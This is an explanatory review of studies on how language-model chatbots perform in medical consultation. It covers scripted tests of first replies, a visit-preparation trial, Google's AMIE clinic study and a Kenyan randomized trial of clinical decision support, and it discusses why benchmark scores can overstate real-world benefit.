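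In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested one part of the problem, the first exchange, where the Oxford participants often left out information. In July 2026 they sent scripted messages to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one script, the patient starts with a misspelled message about throwing up and maybe having food poisoning, and only later mentions diabetes, a skipped insulin injection and odd breathing. Together these suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency.

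All three models replied to the opening with home care for a stomach upset and a list of warning signs. No reply included a question about long-term illness or regular medicines. Across four cases and three models, 9 of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. The other three replies were to a case that opened with "chest hurt", and all of them began with emergency signs. Replies were most likely to skip the questions when the patient's description sounded harmless.

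A short general instruction to ask questions before giving advice reduced the 9 cases to none, so developers could change part of this weakness. But even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines at the start. When a patient announced a dangerous plan, such as going to sleep, the models nearly always objected (8 of 9 times without the instruction). These were single runs of scripts chosen to expose the problem, so the counts don't estimate how often it happens.

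People seem willing to answer a chatbot's questions before getting an answer. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four Google studies with 163 participants in total. In a blinded comparison, people rated a chatbot that actively sought context as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. The study measured people's opinions of the conversation, not whether they made better decisions afterwards.

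The models' advice is uneven even without a person in between. A triage study that *CARE-Bench* cites found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care. Hua and colleagues add that in borderline cases, its advice shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when friends or family played down the symptoms. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes a test of 22 ChatGPT versions on 45 real patients' cases. Marvin Kopka, who led the study, says people assume from near-perfect exam scores that the models also give patients reliable advice, which his results contradict.

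Current models still have some of the faults that could have caused the Oxford result, but no available study measures whether lay people fare better or worse with them than with a search engine.

### Do clinicians' ratings match users' own?

In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) checked whether clinicians' judgements of a chatbot agree with what its users report. Between November 2025 and May 2026, 802 US adults used a chatbot in Google's health app to prepare for a doctor's visit. Some got a plain chatbot, and others got one instructed to gather context, explain what to expect, suggest questions for the doctor and write a summary. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

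| Measure | Plain chatbot | Structured chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians rated the preparation comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Users felt prepared for the visit | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Users felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Users were satisfied | 62.0% | 74.0% |

Clinicians and users both favoured the structured chatbot. However, clinicians' ratings of individual conversations were not significantly correlated with users' ratings of how prepared they felt.

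Tan and colleagues tested whether the correlations exceeded 0.30, so a weaker correlation could exist. Only one clinician rated each conversation, and single ratings are noisy. Clinicians' ratings could therefore poorly predict which conversations helped and still identify the better chatbot on average, as they did in this study. But one comparison between two chatbots can't establish that clinicians' ratings usually identify the better one.

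The study also had no group without a language model, so it can't show whether using one works better than writing a list of questions on paper. Users completed the survey after only 460 of the 866 conversations, and those who felt prepared may not have had better appointments. The team sent a follow-up survey about the visits two weeks later but received answers for only 95 conversations.

### A chatbot in a Boston clinic

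In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) with real patients. AMIE had already done well with actors playing patients. In the new study, patients with an urgent appointment at a Boston primary care clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE took their history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss, and the clinician received the transcript. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress.

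The physicians stopped none of the 100 completed conversations. They commented in three, once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was in the future. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats. Zero stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3.6%. The clinic's staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, so the most dangerous conversations were unlikely to occur.

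For the 98 patients who attended their appointment, three doctors established the final diagnosis from medical records eight weeks later. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included it in 90% of cases and put it first in 56%. These figures are probably a little too high, because the treating clinicians could read AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnosis, and in 52 cases no test confirmed that diagnosis. Blinded evaluators found AMIE's treatment plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective.

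The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that AMIE improved anyone's care. It did find problems that a fixed set of questions could not. Two patients wanted help with something other than the complaint in their records. About 7% of those who enrolled couldn't finish because of device problems or departures from the protocol, although the study had only accepted people with a computer. In 16 of 60 surveys, the clinician had not had a chance to read the transcript, so the history in it could not have helped them, however well it would score on a rubric.

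### A trial with patient outcomes

The strongest evidence on outcomes comes from a trial of AI help for clinicians at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a language model in the electronic record system. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The model commented automatically as they wrote their notes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and an expert panel decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

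Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it. The two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. The plausible effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

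In a review of 2,000 visits, the notes were better when the model was used. The odds that they contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times higher, and the odds that they contained an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times higher. Someone who evaluated only the notes would have concluded that the model was a success.

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) is a useful contrast because it reports a free-text benchmark that many of the same researchers ran in Kenya. Nurses wrote the cases, and family physicians rated answers to 507 of them without knowing who had written each answer. Five models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72 out of 5 for agreement with guidelines, while Kenyan doctors averaged 2.86. The models also scored better than the doctors on likelihood of harm.

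Such a large lead on the benchmark doesn't necessarily mean that giving clinicians a model would prevent many treatment failures. The doctors in the benchmark were mostly in their first year of practice, while the trial involved clinical officers. The benchmark also compares a model with a clinician, whereas the trial compares clinicians who have a model with clinicians who don't. And when treatment fails for only 2% of patients, even perfect advice can lower the failure rate by at most two percentage points.

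Users also have to follow a model's advice for it to help. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings in the trial and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, and the panel thought that 71.6% of those decisions were unjustified. As in the Oxford study, users left much of the model's correct advice out of their final decisions, although these users had medical training.

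Trials like this are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.
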